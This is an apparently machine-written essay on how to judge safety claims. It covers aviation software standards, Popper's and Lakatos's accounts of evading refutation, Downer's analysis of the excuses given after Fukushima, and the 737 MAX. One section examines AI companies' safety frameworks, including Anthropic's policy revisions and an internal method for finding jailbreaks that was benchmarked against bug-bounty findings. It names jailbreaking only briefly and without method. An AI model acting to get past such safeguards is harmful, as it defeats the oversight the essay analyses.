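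The participants first had to decide what it means for a standard to work. It might reduce uncertainty about how software behaves, prevent the mistakes that led to past accidents, make developers more competent, keep incompetent companies out, or give certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design. Each effect calls for different evidence. A standard could keep incompetent companies out just by being difficult, even if none of its steps improved anyone's software.

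Defenders of DO-178B usually point to aviation's safety record. Daniels wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and that nobody had blamed a software failure for the loss of an airliner carrying passengers. He found this comforting but surprising, since no published data showed how well DO-178B worked. Graydon and Holloway find the argument from this record unconvincing. Careful developers may follow the standard and also build safe software, so their care, rather than the standard, could explain the record. The National Research Council likewise thought the industry's safety culture probably deserved much of the credit, though it allowed that standards may help create that culture.

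The record also leaves out failures caused by faulty requirements, which are outside DO-178C's remit. Rushby points out that investigators have traced some serious incidents to such requirements. In 2018 and 2019, after Daniels wrote, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed when flight-control software pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. If the software did what its requirements specified, even these crashes don't count against the record. The record is therefore evidence for the second premise at best, and anyone who cites it to show that airliner software is *safe* still needs the third.

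Daniels did find one test that was more direct. Andy German had used static analysis, in which tools search a program for errors without running it, and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. This is weaker evidence against the standard than it seems. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A and 69 for Level B, but only 26 for Level D, so a comparison between A and D would be more informative. Daniels proposed a similar comparison. One team would verify an existing open-source program, such as OpenSSL, to Level D. A second team would verify the same program to Level C and then do the extra work for B and A. Researchers could then compare the defects that each level of effort uncovered, though they still wouldn't know how many of those defects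 could hurt anyone.

McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, thinks nobody can feasibly link standards to accident rates. He proposes checking instead whether the higher levels of a standard reduce uncertainty about the software more than the lower levels do. Experts would review this first, followed by experiments and analysis of company data. He suspects that some standards would fail, such as EN 50128, a European standard for railway software.

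Other participants suggested testing for conditions that any standard must meet to work, such as whether different assessors interpret it the same way. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, had already required that assessors be able to determine compliance objectively. If two competent auditors disagree about whether the shuttle company followed standard S, even the first premise is in doubt. But Graydon and Holloway note that such tests can only reveal problems, since a standard that every auditor reads the same way may still do nothing for safety.

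### Process evidence or product evidence

Some researchers would rather base safety arguments on evidence about the finished software. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, compare software certification with the certification of a baby walker. Testers certify the walker by running precisely defined tests on it and measuring the results, whereas software certifiers look mainly at how developers built the program.

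In *Software Safety* (2001), McDermid asked whether risk actually varies with a standard's levels. He answered, as quoted by Habli and colleagues, that the evidence "does not support the assumptions" that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he didn't regard his assessment as conclusive. He discussed the advantages of evidence about the product, but concluded that neither this approach nor the process-based one could readily show that developers had reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable.

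Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between a good process and the failure rate a system needs. A rigorous process is a reason to trust its outputs, such as test reports, but someone still has to argue that those outputs show a particular safety function works. The shuttle company might have impeccable records of 4,000 tests, none of which involved a person stepping out from behind a van. Habli and colleagues want developers to start with the function, here braking when the sensors report a person, and then work out what evidence would show that the software performs it.

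The National Research Council's committee noted that people sometimes claim extraordinary dependability for critical systems because the developers followed a particular process, and it called such claims "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". A factory manager can judge a process by sampling its products because they are all alike, but software engineers rarely build the same thing twice, so one program is poor evidence about the next. The committee concluded that nobody should declare software dependable because of the method used to build it. It still accepted process evidence for some purposes, such as showing that the software in use is the same as what engineers tested.

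Product evidence is also limited. Habli and colleagues report that testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 hours. Airliner software needs a rate at least 100,000 times lower, so a product-based case must rely on argument for most of the difference, and that argument may be bad. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) notes that an independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found the aircraft's safety case worthless. The paper suggests that the many people who write and use a standard may provide stronger support than a single safety case can.

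Some of the people involved now favour combining standards with safety cases. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises both relying on standards alone and writing safety cases that ignore the experience recorded in standards. Guerra and Sheridan, in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification*, also hold that the two approaches are compatible for nuclear software. This seems right, because the two kinds of evidence have different uses. Tests of the shuttle's software are evidence about whether it has property P, and records of the process help us decide whether to believe the tests.

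### The case for process claims

People can check a process claim before the system can hurt anyone, while outcome data on rare harms can take years or centuries to accumulate. A regulator who ignored how engineers had developed a new airliner would have little other evidence for judging its safety.

Rushby and colleagues offer the best account of how process evidence could justify confidence in outcomes. They start, as conservative Bayesian inference does, from the probability *p* that the software has no dangerous faults. If faulty software fails on any one flight with probability *q*, the probability of completing *n* flights without a failure is

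p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. If the development process justifies 99% confidence that the software is free of dangerous faults, the probability of no failure is at least 99%, whether the aircraft type makes a thousand flights or a hundred million. The formula also explains why assurance can be valuable even when it finds no faults. Rushby and colleagues don't expect reviewers at that stage to find any, and would seriously doubt the development process if any turned up.

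The argument then depends on where *p* comes from. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. Another method they suggest is to count how many such systems have been in use without failing in this way. They acknowledge weaknesses in both methods. The certifiers may already believe the second premise, so their opinions would be a poor test of it.

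The count is more useful because it could provide evidence against the standard. If *p* is 99%, we should expect about one faulty system in 100, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. Supporting the 99% figure would take roughly 300 comparable systems with none found faulty. Even then, some might contain faults that had not yet caused a failure.

### What a process claim needs

*5 Criteria for Credibility*, a set of slides, describes process arguments as arguments by "delegation", which are acceptable for consumers but not for producers. A shuttle passenger may have no choice but to trust the standard, but the company that built the shuttle should be able to explain why following the standard made it safer.

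To do so, it has to state all three premises. For the first, it should name the edition of the standard and let someone outside the company inspect the records. For the second, it should choose a property that the software could lack even after a perfect audit, such as "sends the brake command within half a second of detecting a person" rather than "developed with care". The company then needs evidence that the software has this property, either from tests of this shuttle or from a comparison of systems built to the standard with systems built in other ways. For the third, it should describe the route and its hazards, and make the argument again if it moves the shuttle to another town.

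Once the company has stated all three premises, more collisions than the town's limit allows would mean that at least one premise is false. If an audit confirms that the company followed the standard, and tests confirm that the brake command arrives in time, the third premise must be the false one. A company that has stated only the first premise can keep repeating it, or look for a broken rule to blame for the collisions.

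### Complying with one's own framework

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more capable. Suppose one announces that it released a new model in compliance with its framework. This is a claim about process, measured against a standard the company wrote itself. If the framework forbids releasing a model above a certain level of capability without certain safeguards, the announcement implies that the model was below that level or that the safeguards were in place. An internal memo showing that neither was true would refute the claim, but a terrorist attack planned with the model's help would not, because the company could still have followed its framework.

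The announcement implies nothing about harm without two other premises. One would be that the company's tests detect dangerous capabilities and its safeguards block their use. The other would be that this keeps the risk acceptably low, given who uses the model and how hard they try to get around the safeguards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and describes it as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the policy originally set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic would no longer halt development of a potentially dangerous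 model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

Suppose a company's tests show that its model is dangerous, its safeguards are not ready, a rival has already released a similar model, and the company carries on anyway. This would refute the statement "we complied with our policy" under the old rule but not under the new one. The statement's wording hasn't changed, so someone who reads only the statement cannot tell that fewer things could now refute it.

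Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version since February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A claim of compliance with the policy therefore needs a version number and a date. Anthropic publishes earlier versions, many with the changes marked, so outsiders can work out which rules applied when.

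City AM quotes a spokesperson as saying Anthropic had warned from the beginning that it would need to revise the policy rapidly. That warning is a fair defence of changing a rule, and a later revision doesn't make an earlier statement of compliance false. But the warning is also a reason not to use compliance to predict what a company will do under pressure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he thanks it for announcing the change openly. In a second post on version 3.0, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

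A weaker rule doesn't reliably predict what a company will do either. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

Mowshowitz's description also seems too sweeping for some parts of the new arrangement. Anthropic now has to publish a roadmap of its safety plans, and outside reviewers are to examine its risk reports, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. One roadmap goal was to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks, or ways past a model's safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to at least match the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they discover.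 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the goal had a deadline and a test that the new system could have failed, so the claim is easier to check than a bare statement of compliance. It is still a claim about how well Anthropic searches for jailbreaks. An outcome claim would have to state how often people get past the safeguards when the model is in use.

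## Popper's list of evasions, applied to safety arguments

Suppose the shuttle company makes a claim about outcomes instead of its intentions: "The shuttle stops before touching anyone in its lane." The shuttle then hits a woman crossing the road. This contradicts the claim, but the company can keep making it if it changes something else. Philosophers have argued since the 1930s about when such changes are legitimate.

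### An objection that Popper accepted

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach objected to Popper's criterion soon after Popper first published it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that no theory can be refuted, because people can protect any theory with an ad hoc manoeuvre. The objection is still popular. *Popper vs Conventionalism*, a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, replies to someone who made it on Twitter and quotes Popper's response, "I must admit the justice of this criticism".

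In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper attributes the objection to conventionalists, who regard the laws of nature as definitions that people have chosen. For example, a conventionalist can make a melting point of about 335°C part of the meaning of "lead". If a metal that otherwise resembles lead melts at some other temperature, it simply isn't lead. Popper lists four "conventionalist stratagems" for saving a theory from an observation:

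- add an ad hoc assumption
- change a definition
- doubt the experimenter's reliability, or call him a liar
- doubt the competence of the theorist who sees a problem.

Popper answers by proposing that scientists decide never to save a theory by one of these stratagems, and that they test the theory again if they find someone has done so.

Popper admits that argument alone can't settle his dispute with the conventionalists, who want certainty from science while he wants new discoveries. His decision not to use their stratagems seems easier to justify in safety work. If the shuttle company keeps the right to use all four, its claim, however clearly worded, rules out nothing that could happen to a passenger.

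### A new operating assumption

The company originally calculated that a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h would detect a person 10 metres ahead, cover almost 3 metres before the brakes came on, and stop in another 5. After the collision, the company says that wet leaves doubled the braking distance. If so, the shuttle would have needed about 13 metres to stop.

Popper accepts a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. The assumption about leaves has consequences that the company could check. The shuttle should take about 10 metres to brake on a test track covered in wet leaves, and its logs from the previous autumn should show longer stopping distances on streets with trees. If the shuttle brakes in 5 metres on the leaves, the explanation is wrong and the company has to find another.

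Suppose the company instead blames "an exceptional combination of conditions". This is an ad hoc assumption in Popper's sense. Nobody can recreate the combination on a track or look for it in the logs, because all anyone knows about it is that it caused the collision. The company could give the same explanation for any later collision.

It isn't always obvious which assumptions are ad hoc. Popper's example of an ad hoc assumption was the suggestion by the physicists George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that moving objects contract. This would explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Popper wrote that the suggestion had no falsifiable consequences. After Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that this was wrong, Popper acknowledged the mistake and said only that the suggestion was less testable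 than Einstein's special relativity. Before calling the company's explanation ad hoc, a critic should therefore look for testable consequences that the company has overlooked.

### A new definition of "failure"

In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) imagines a man who believes that all swans are white. When shown a swan of another colour, he replies that it can't be a swan, because swans are essentially white. With this definition, no bird could refute his belief.

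The shuttle company might decide that a collision counts as a failure only if the automatic system was in control at impact. The attendant had grabbed the brake lever half a second before the shuttle hit the woman, so this collision would not count. Regulators can also narrow their definitions this way, as when the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped counting meltdowns as credible accidents.

Popper allows useful changes of definition, but he forbids making them secretly, and he wants scientists to re-examine the altered theory as if it were new. If the company has a good reason to count its automatic system's collisions separately, it should announce the change and recount its past collisions under both definitions. If there were five last year under the old definition and one under the new, the town can see how much of the improvement came from the definition.

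### A discounted log or witness

The shuttle's log might show that the software sent the brake command a second late. The company could reply that the recorder is unreliable, just as an AI company might blame a misconfigured evaluation for its model's misbehaviour.

Such doubts are sometimes justified, but Popper's rule is to accept a repeatable experiment unless there are counter-experiments. A collision isn't repeatable, but the company can test the recorder on a bench by sending it signals at known times and checking whether it records them late.

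The company also has to apply its doubts consistently. If it now says these recorders can be wrong by a second, and the same type of recorder supplied the 4,000 braking records in the safety case, those records are no longer good evidence that the shuttle brakes on time. To discard only the unfavourable log, the company needs a reason other than the result to think that this recorder was worse than the others.

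Isaac Newton offers an example of doing this properly. *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1970) recounts that Newton visited the Astronomer Royal, John Flamsteed, in 1694 and told him to reinterpret some observations that contradicted Newton's theory of the moon. Newton also taught Flamsteed a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his data accordingly. This was more than a stratagem because a theory of this kind also applies to other observations, including ones that Newton might have preferred to leave alone.

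### A dismissed critic

Suppose an outside engineer had warned a year earlier that the shuttle couldn't stop in time on wet leaves, and the company had replied that she had never worked on automated vehicles and that its own specialists would explain later why leaves were not a problem.

Popper's example of the fourth stratagem has the same two parts. The philosopher Hugo Dingler believed that physicists would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation, so he could attribute anyone's doubts to a lack of insight. Popper's counter-rule is to disregard mere appeals to derivations that somebody will discover later. The town should likewise ignore the promised explanation until someone provides it.

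The engineer's inexperience could be a reason to check her work more carefully. But if she is wrong, one of her figures or steps must be wrong, and the company can say which without mentioning her career. For instance, it could show that the camera detects people at 20 metres rather than 10.

Critics can use the same stratagems. If a critic predicts that the shuttle will injure someone within a year and no one is injured, she can decide afterwards that she meant a near miss.

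### Albert's generalisation

Popper did not claim his list was complete, and he warned investigators, particularly in sociology and psychology, to expect new stratagems. The German philosopher Hans Albert used the broader term "immunization strategies" for ways of protecting beliefs in any field from criticism. Paitlová (2025), in *Hans Albert a kritická racionalita*, traces Albert's rejection of dogma and final certainty through science, ethics and questions about the meaning of life.

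Albert argued that nobody can fully justify any belief. If someone keeps asking the shuttle company why it trusts its braking figures, the company can keep giving reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at an assumption it refuses to defend. Albert concluded that people should stop looking for complete justification and keep all their beliefs open to criticism.

This is useful advice for anyone writing a safety case, because every safety case has to rely on some assumptions it doesn't argue for. The company may assume that the town will sweep the streets in autumn. This would become an immunizing move if the company refused to reconsider the assumption when somebody produced photographs of leaves left on the streets.

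### Duhem and the choice of what to blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the standard reason for thinking that refutations are less decisive than they look. Scientists need many assumptions to derive a prediction. If the prediction turns out to be false, at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which one. Popper agrees that a failed prediction falsifies the whole system used to derive it.

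The company's prediction that the shuttle would stop for the woman relied on assumptions about the camera, the software, the brakes, the tyres and the state of the road. The collision shows that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, and the company can blame whatever is cheapest to fix.

Duhem's point is less of a problem for testing a safety claim than for testing a theory in physics. Physicists cannot observe Newton's law of gravitation directly, so they test it through predictions that also depend on other assumptions. But "the shuttle stops before touching anyone in its lane" is a prediction about what people will observe. If the report of the collision is true, the claim is false, whichever part of the shuttle caused it. Duhem's problem arises only when the company tries to identify which of the narrower claims in its safety case was wrong. The argument from those claims to the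 top-level claim may also be flawed, since such arguments are rarely proofs.

A safety case also lists many of its assumptions, and engineers can often test them one at a time, for example by measuring the brakes on a rig without putting the shuttle on the road. But no list is complete. Lakatos points out that scientific theories usually assume, without stating it, that nothing else is interfering. If the safety case never mentioned leaves, the company has to add them to its list of assumptions and record that the list was incomplete.

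The history of astronomy suggests how to choose among the listed assumptions. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, argues that they were right to keep Newton's law. It had far more evidence behind it than the assumption that no other planet lay beyond Uranus, which astronomers had made merely for convenience because they knew so little about that region.

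As with the faulty clock, the shuttle company should first suspect whichever assumption had the least support *before* the collision. If it tested the brakes every morning but never the tyres on leaves, it should start with the tyres. This is only a guide, though. Popper notes that decisive advances often come from changing an assumption that seemed too obvious to question, as Einstein did with the idea that two events are either simultaneous or not.

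### Lakatos on reasonable stubbornness

Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to protect a theory. In his imaginary example, a planet strays from the path predicted by Newton's theory, but a physicist never considers giving up the theory. He first suggests that a second planet is pulling the first off course. When a new telescope fails to find the second planet, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments.

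Each of this physicist's suggestions predicted something that astronomers could look for, although he may look like the shuttle company at its worst. Lakatos describes science as a series of research programmes. Each has a *hard core*, such as Newton's laws, which scientists agree not to give up, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if each change predicts new facts and observers occasionally confirm at least some of them. Otherwise, it is degenerating.

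Lakatos's standard improves on Popper's rule in one way. If the company revises its claim to exclude streets covered in wet leaves, the new claim permits a collision that the old one ruled out. The new claim therefore lacks one of the old claim's potential falsifiers, so Popper's basic comparison can never rank it as more falsifiable. Lakatos requires only that the new theory keep the part of the old one that has not failed and predict something new.

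Someone could meet this requirement by attaching an unrelated prediction. For example, the company could blame the collision on an exceptional combination of conditions and add that the shuttle's doors will close within three seconds. The revised safety case rules out slow doors, which the old one didn't, but the doors' speed has nothing to do with the collision. Lakatos therefore concluded that the additions must be more closely connected to the original theory. In a safety case, the new prediction should follow from the assumption that explains the accident.

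The rest of Lakatos's account suits safety claims less well. He allows a research programme to go through a long series of apparent refutations before its predictions succeed. In physics, that patience uses up time and grant money, but on the road it could lead to more broken wrists. Engineers may reasonably treat "automated shuttles can be made safe enough for towns" as a hard core and keep working on it through many failures. They should not protect the claim about the shuttle now carrying passengers in the same way. While the company tests its explanation, it should run the shuttle as if the explanation might be wrong, for instance by slowing it down everywhere.

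Lakatos also held that scientists should not count a theory as falsified until they have a better one. A town has no reason to follow this rule, since it can take a shuttle off the road without a replacement.

### Can a claim avoid refutation at all?

In a doctoral thesis, Bamford objects to the idea that a refutation can be avoided. A person can avoid a missile because missiles sometimes miss, but a claim that has been proved false is false, and nothing anyone does later can change that. If the claim is true, it was never refuted, so there was nothing to avoid.

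Bamford thinks Popper went wrong by confusing a sentence with what it says. Someone who redefines "swan" can still say "all swans are white", but he is now making a different claim, and his original claim remains false. The metaphor of immunization is misleading because an immunized cat is still the same cat, whereas someone who rewords a refuted claim has replaced it with another. Bamford accepts that people can protect a *belief*, for example by refusing to look at the arguments against it.

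This seems right, but the evasions still matter in practice. Passengers board the shuttle, and the town lets it run, because they believe it is safe. A company that maintains this belief by quietly changing the meaning of "failure" has achieved what it wanted, even though its original claim is still false. Bamford's argument does show that the company should keep a record of the original claim, because otherwise people will treat the old and new claims as the same.

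Bamford also disputes that retreating to a weaker claim is always bad, and safety engineers should agree with him. If the shuttle cannot stop safely on wet leaves, passengers are safer when the company says so and keeps the shuttle off them, even though its safety claim then covers fewer conditions.

### Three questions about a revision

Some of Popper's approach survives these objections. People can legitimately change a safety case after an accident, and often they must. To tell a legitimate revision from an immunizing move, a reader can ask three questions:

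1. Does the revision forbid something that the old safety case allowed, and does this follow from the new assumption?
2. Can someone check the new assumption without relying on the event that prompted it?
3. Did the company record that the old claim was false?

Suppose the company writes: "Our claim of 1 March was false. Wet leaves double the shuttle's braking distance. From today, it will travel at no more than 10 km/h on them, and will stop within 4 metres." The new safety case forbids the shuttle from running at 20 km/h on wet leaves, which the old one allowed. The new speed limit and stopping distance follow from the explanation, and anyone with a speed log, a tape measure and some wet leaves can check them. The first sentence of the company's statement, which admits that the earlier claim was false, answers the third question.

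An explanation can pass the second question but fail the first. For example, the company might use weather records, which anyone can check, to show that it was raining that afternoon, but not say how rain affects the shuttle or change how the shuttle runs. The same questions apply to the explanations given after Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Companies may find the third question the most embarrassing, because answering it means counting their mistakes. Lakatos held that people should judge a series of theories rather than each one alone, and this applies to successive versions of a safety case. If the company has had to withdraw six claims in two years, the town should be less confident in the seventh than it was in the first, unless the failures are becoming rarer or less serious. This holds even if each replacement was an honest and testable improvement. The town can judge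 the trend only if the company has kept all six claims on file.

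## Assumptions added after an accident

After a real accident, many people offer explanations at once, and it is often unclear which claim each one protects. In the shuttle example, everyone knew which claim the company was revising when it blamed wet leaves. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer sorted through the explanations that officials, engineers and journalists gave for the meltdowns of March 2011. Nuclear authorities had promised for decades that Japanese reactors were safe, and he wanted to know why people kept believing such promises. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power, but the number of reactors proposed, planned or under construction worldwide rose from 547 before the accident to 558 a year later.

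After the accident, nobody could still claim that Fukushima was safe, but the belief survived that experts can calculate the chance of a meltdown reliably enough for governments to act on the figure. Downer found four arguments that protect this belief, and he calls them the interpretive, relevance, compliance and redemption defences. He took his examples from newspaper columns, official reports and press conferences. In a later paper, he explains that he didn't separate these sources because journalists, regulators and the industry depend so heavily on one another. His work therefore shows that people made these arguments, but not how common each one was or that any one person relied on all four.

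### "The assessment did not fail"

A plant's *design basis* is the set of conditions its engineers assume it must withstand. If the design basis includes floods of up to ten metres, and a twenty-metre flood wrecks the plant, the engineers can reply that they never claimed it would survive such a flood. This *interpretive defence* protects the claim that the assessors made no error. The American Nuclear Society used it when it suggested that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'", given the scale of a natural disaster that the original design had not considered.

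The defence is sometimes sound. Engineers put reactors inside containment buildings because they expect some things to go wrong, so a broken valve, or even an accident that stays inside the building, may be consistent with what the assessors predicted. Downer replies that choosing the design basis is part of the assessment. An assessor who plans for the wrong flood has misjudged the plant's safety, even if the rest of the calculation is careful.

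Collins's *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (2022) is a hostile commentary on Downer's paper, drawing on what he describes as a full working lifetime in the industry. But he too dismisses the appeal to conditions "beyond design basis" as "just semantics", because the assessors can still be at fault for leaving those conditions out.

To show that the defence is sound for Fukushima, the assessors would need pre-2011 documents that gave the probability of a wave higher than the plant could withstand and included the resulting meltdowns in the overall accident rate. They would also need geological evidence that this probability was about right. The wave would then be bad luck that the assessment had allowed for, but the geological record of earlier waves on that coast suggests that it was not.

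### "It does not bear on other plants"

People who use the *relevance defence* give up the assessment of one plant to protect the assessments of all the others. The British columnist George Monbiot called Fukushima "a crappy old plant", and wrote that using it to argue against new reactors was like using the Hindenburg airship disaster to argue against modern air travel. Others pointed out that Japan's nuclear regulator answered to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power.

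Some accidents have local causes. If a mechanic fits the wrong brake pads to one shuttle, and the workshop's records show the right pads on all the others, a collision involving that shuttle is little reason to doubt the rest. Anyone who argues this way about reactors has to identify the feature that caused the accident and show that other plants lack it. Monbiot offered the right kind of evidence when he noted that a newer plant nearby, Fukushima Daini, did not fail in the tsunami. But we can't tell from one comparison whether the newer design saved Daini or the wave did less damage there.

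Downer objects that an American company designed Fukushima's reactors, that 23 American plants still used the same design, and that regulators had repeatedly reassessed these reactors with updated methods and declared them safe. If the design was plainly inadequate, regulators missed it in every review. A better reactor also does not prove that the assessment is better, because the people vouching for the new design may be using methods much like those that passed the old one.

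The relevance defence also has a poor record. In 1983, the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that the design of a Soviet reactor type made a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island "practically impossible". Three years later, a reactor of that type exploded at Chernobyl, and Western officials called the explosion "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". If every accident is relevant only to the plant where it happened, no series of accidents can count against the method of assessment.

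The defence can be tested without waiting for another meltdown. If Japan was unusual in underestimating earthquakes, earthquakes at American plants should not exceed their designers' predictions. Downer reports that less than six months after Fukushima, an earthquake that exceeded its designers' predictions shook the North Anna plant in Virginia. It caused no meltdown, but it showed that the mistake was not unique to Japan.

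### "People broke the rules"

A Japanese parliamentary commission called Fukushima a "man-made" disaster. Journalists reported that the plant's operator, TEPCO, had covered up regulatory breaches for years, including by concealing data about cracked pipes. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that the accident was preventable and revealed no previously unknown fatal flaw in nuclear power.

Such findings can support the *compliance defence*, the claim that the calculations would have been right if people had obeyed the rules. Every assessment of a technology includes conditions such as "given proper maintenance", so it is legitimate to point out that the staff failed to meet them.

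But people break some rules in every organisation. Downer argues that an assessor who ignores this makes the same sort of mistake as one who misjudges how often earthquakes happen. The mistake may hardly matter in most industries, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that a reactor will run for 100,000 years between severe accidents, because even very rare lapses could then cause most of the risk.

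He adds that no set of rules covers every situation. The sociologist Brian Wynne argued that the operators at Three Mile Island, whom investigators blamed for the accident, had responded rationally to ambiguous rules and information. The emergency plans at Fukushima did not mention cooling the core with seawater, so the operators broke no rule in those plans if they were slow to try it.

The defence would be sound if the assessors had stated in advance how often they expected staff to break important rules, and if inspection records showed that TEPCO's staff had broken them far more often. Its defenders would also have to show that the plant would have survived the wave if everyone had followed the rules then in force. The Carnegie Endowment concluded only that better practice could have prevented this accident, which is a weaker claim. Downer compares this with crime, where someone could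 have prevented any particular burglary but nobody infers that burglary can be abolished.

### "The flaw has been fixed"

The *redemption defence* is the only one that begins by admitting that the assessors were wrong. After Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its own assessments and found that it had not adequately weighed threats to emergency generators. The European Union announced that it would reassess all its plants, and the IAEA published a five-point plan. These responses protect the claim that people can trust the next assessments, whatever was wrong with the old ones.

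Downer accepts that learning from failure requires revision, but he objects to inferring that an assessment is reliable because someone has corrected one error in it. We still don't know how many other errors remain. His example is the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which lies downstream of a dam. The lead author of an NRC report on flooding claimed that the plant would almost certainly melt down if the dam failed, and that such a failure was hundreds of times more probable than the Japanese tsunami had been. If the lead author was right, none of the new work on tsunamis would make Oconee safer.

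Downer compares the public to Charlie Brown, the comic-strip boy who keeps running up to kick a football because Lucy always has a good reason why she won't pull it away this time. The NRC's response to Fukushima gives some support to this comparison. Downer reports that in March 2012 the NRC issued three "immediately effective" orders on power failures and fuel pools, but gave operators until the end of 2016 to comply. Around the same time, it licensed four new reactors with no binding commitment to adopt the wider lessons of Fukushima. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against licensing them.

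The redemption defence is sound to the extent that the fix is specific and someone has tested it. Collins reports that British nuclear operators gained permanently available mobile pumps and generators after Europe's post-Fukushima reviews, and he accepts that this was a tacit admission that the earlier arrangements were not robust enough. An inspector can check that the pumps are there and that they start. A successful check supports a claim about emergency cooling in Britain, but not a claim that a reactor will melt down less than once in a million years. That claim would need a long operating record and evidence that successive reviews are finding fewer and less serious errors.

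### What the critic defends

Collins mainly objects that Downer singles out nuclear power, when every bridge or dam that collapses also discredits the assessment that passed it. The United States has recorded 1,645 dam failures since 1848, and engineers have learned from them and built more dams. He asks why nobody accuses the oil industry of "disowning Piper Alpha".

He is right that continuing after a failure is normal in engineering. He also identifies a mistake by Downer, who wrote that public decisions about dams and bridges, like those about reactors, assume a negligible chance of catastrophic failure. Dams fail far too often for that. But because they fail often, engineers can compare estimates of dam safety with what has happened, which is much harder to do for reactors.

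The two men hardly disagree about the calculations. Collins puts the historical rate of meltdowns above one in 10,000 reactor-years, more than a hundred times the rate claimed for new designs. He guesses that nobody can calculate probabilities much smaller than that, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. So he thinks nuclear power is worth the risk, but he doesn't defend the published figures. A government could consistently hold both views, but it would then have to plan for meltdowns.

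Collins blames the public for some of the false precision, since people demand absolute assurances and regard any qualification as evasive. Downer found some support for this in 2004 NRC guidelines, which advised officials to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee". This may explain why officials leave out the caveats, but it also makes it unfair for them to rely on those caveats after an accident.

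Collins's better objection is that Downer unfairly treats investigations into the causes of an accident as attempts to excuse it. If every explanation is an excuse and every improvement is a "redemption defence", nothing the industry does could count in its favour, and Downer's thesis would be as well protected from refutation as the one he attacks. Downer mostly avoids this problem. He grants that all four defences contain some truth and, like Duhem, accepts that no disproof is ever conclusive. In his account of airliners, he also allows that a good enough record could vindicate an industry.

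Downer insists that at some point the evidence against a belief becomes too strong to explain away, but he doesn't say where that point is. Unless someone sets a threshold beforehand, he and his opponents can always disagree about whether there have been enough accidents to refute the belief.

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, testing what people had assumed after the first crash. The model had entered service in May 2017 with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. One faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

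Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise this fault as "runaway trim", a familiar problem in which the tail controls move without a command, and would follow a procedure they already knew. According to the aviation magazine *Flying*, Boeing therefore omitted specific training on MCAS. There was already evidence against this assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a scenario in which a Boeing test pilot took ten seconds to respond, with a result classed as "catastrophic".

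On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The crash counted against the assumption that pilots could be relied on to deal with the fault, but it did not show why this crew had failed. One possibility was that they failed because nobody had told them about MCAS, and that a crew who knew what to expect would cope.

Boeing and the FAA acted on that possibility. In an emergency directive in November, the FAA told crews to respond to the symptoms with the existing runaway trim procedure. The aircraft kept carrying passengers while Boeing worked on new software.

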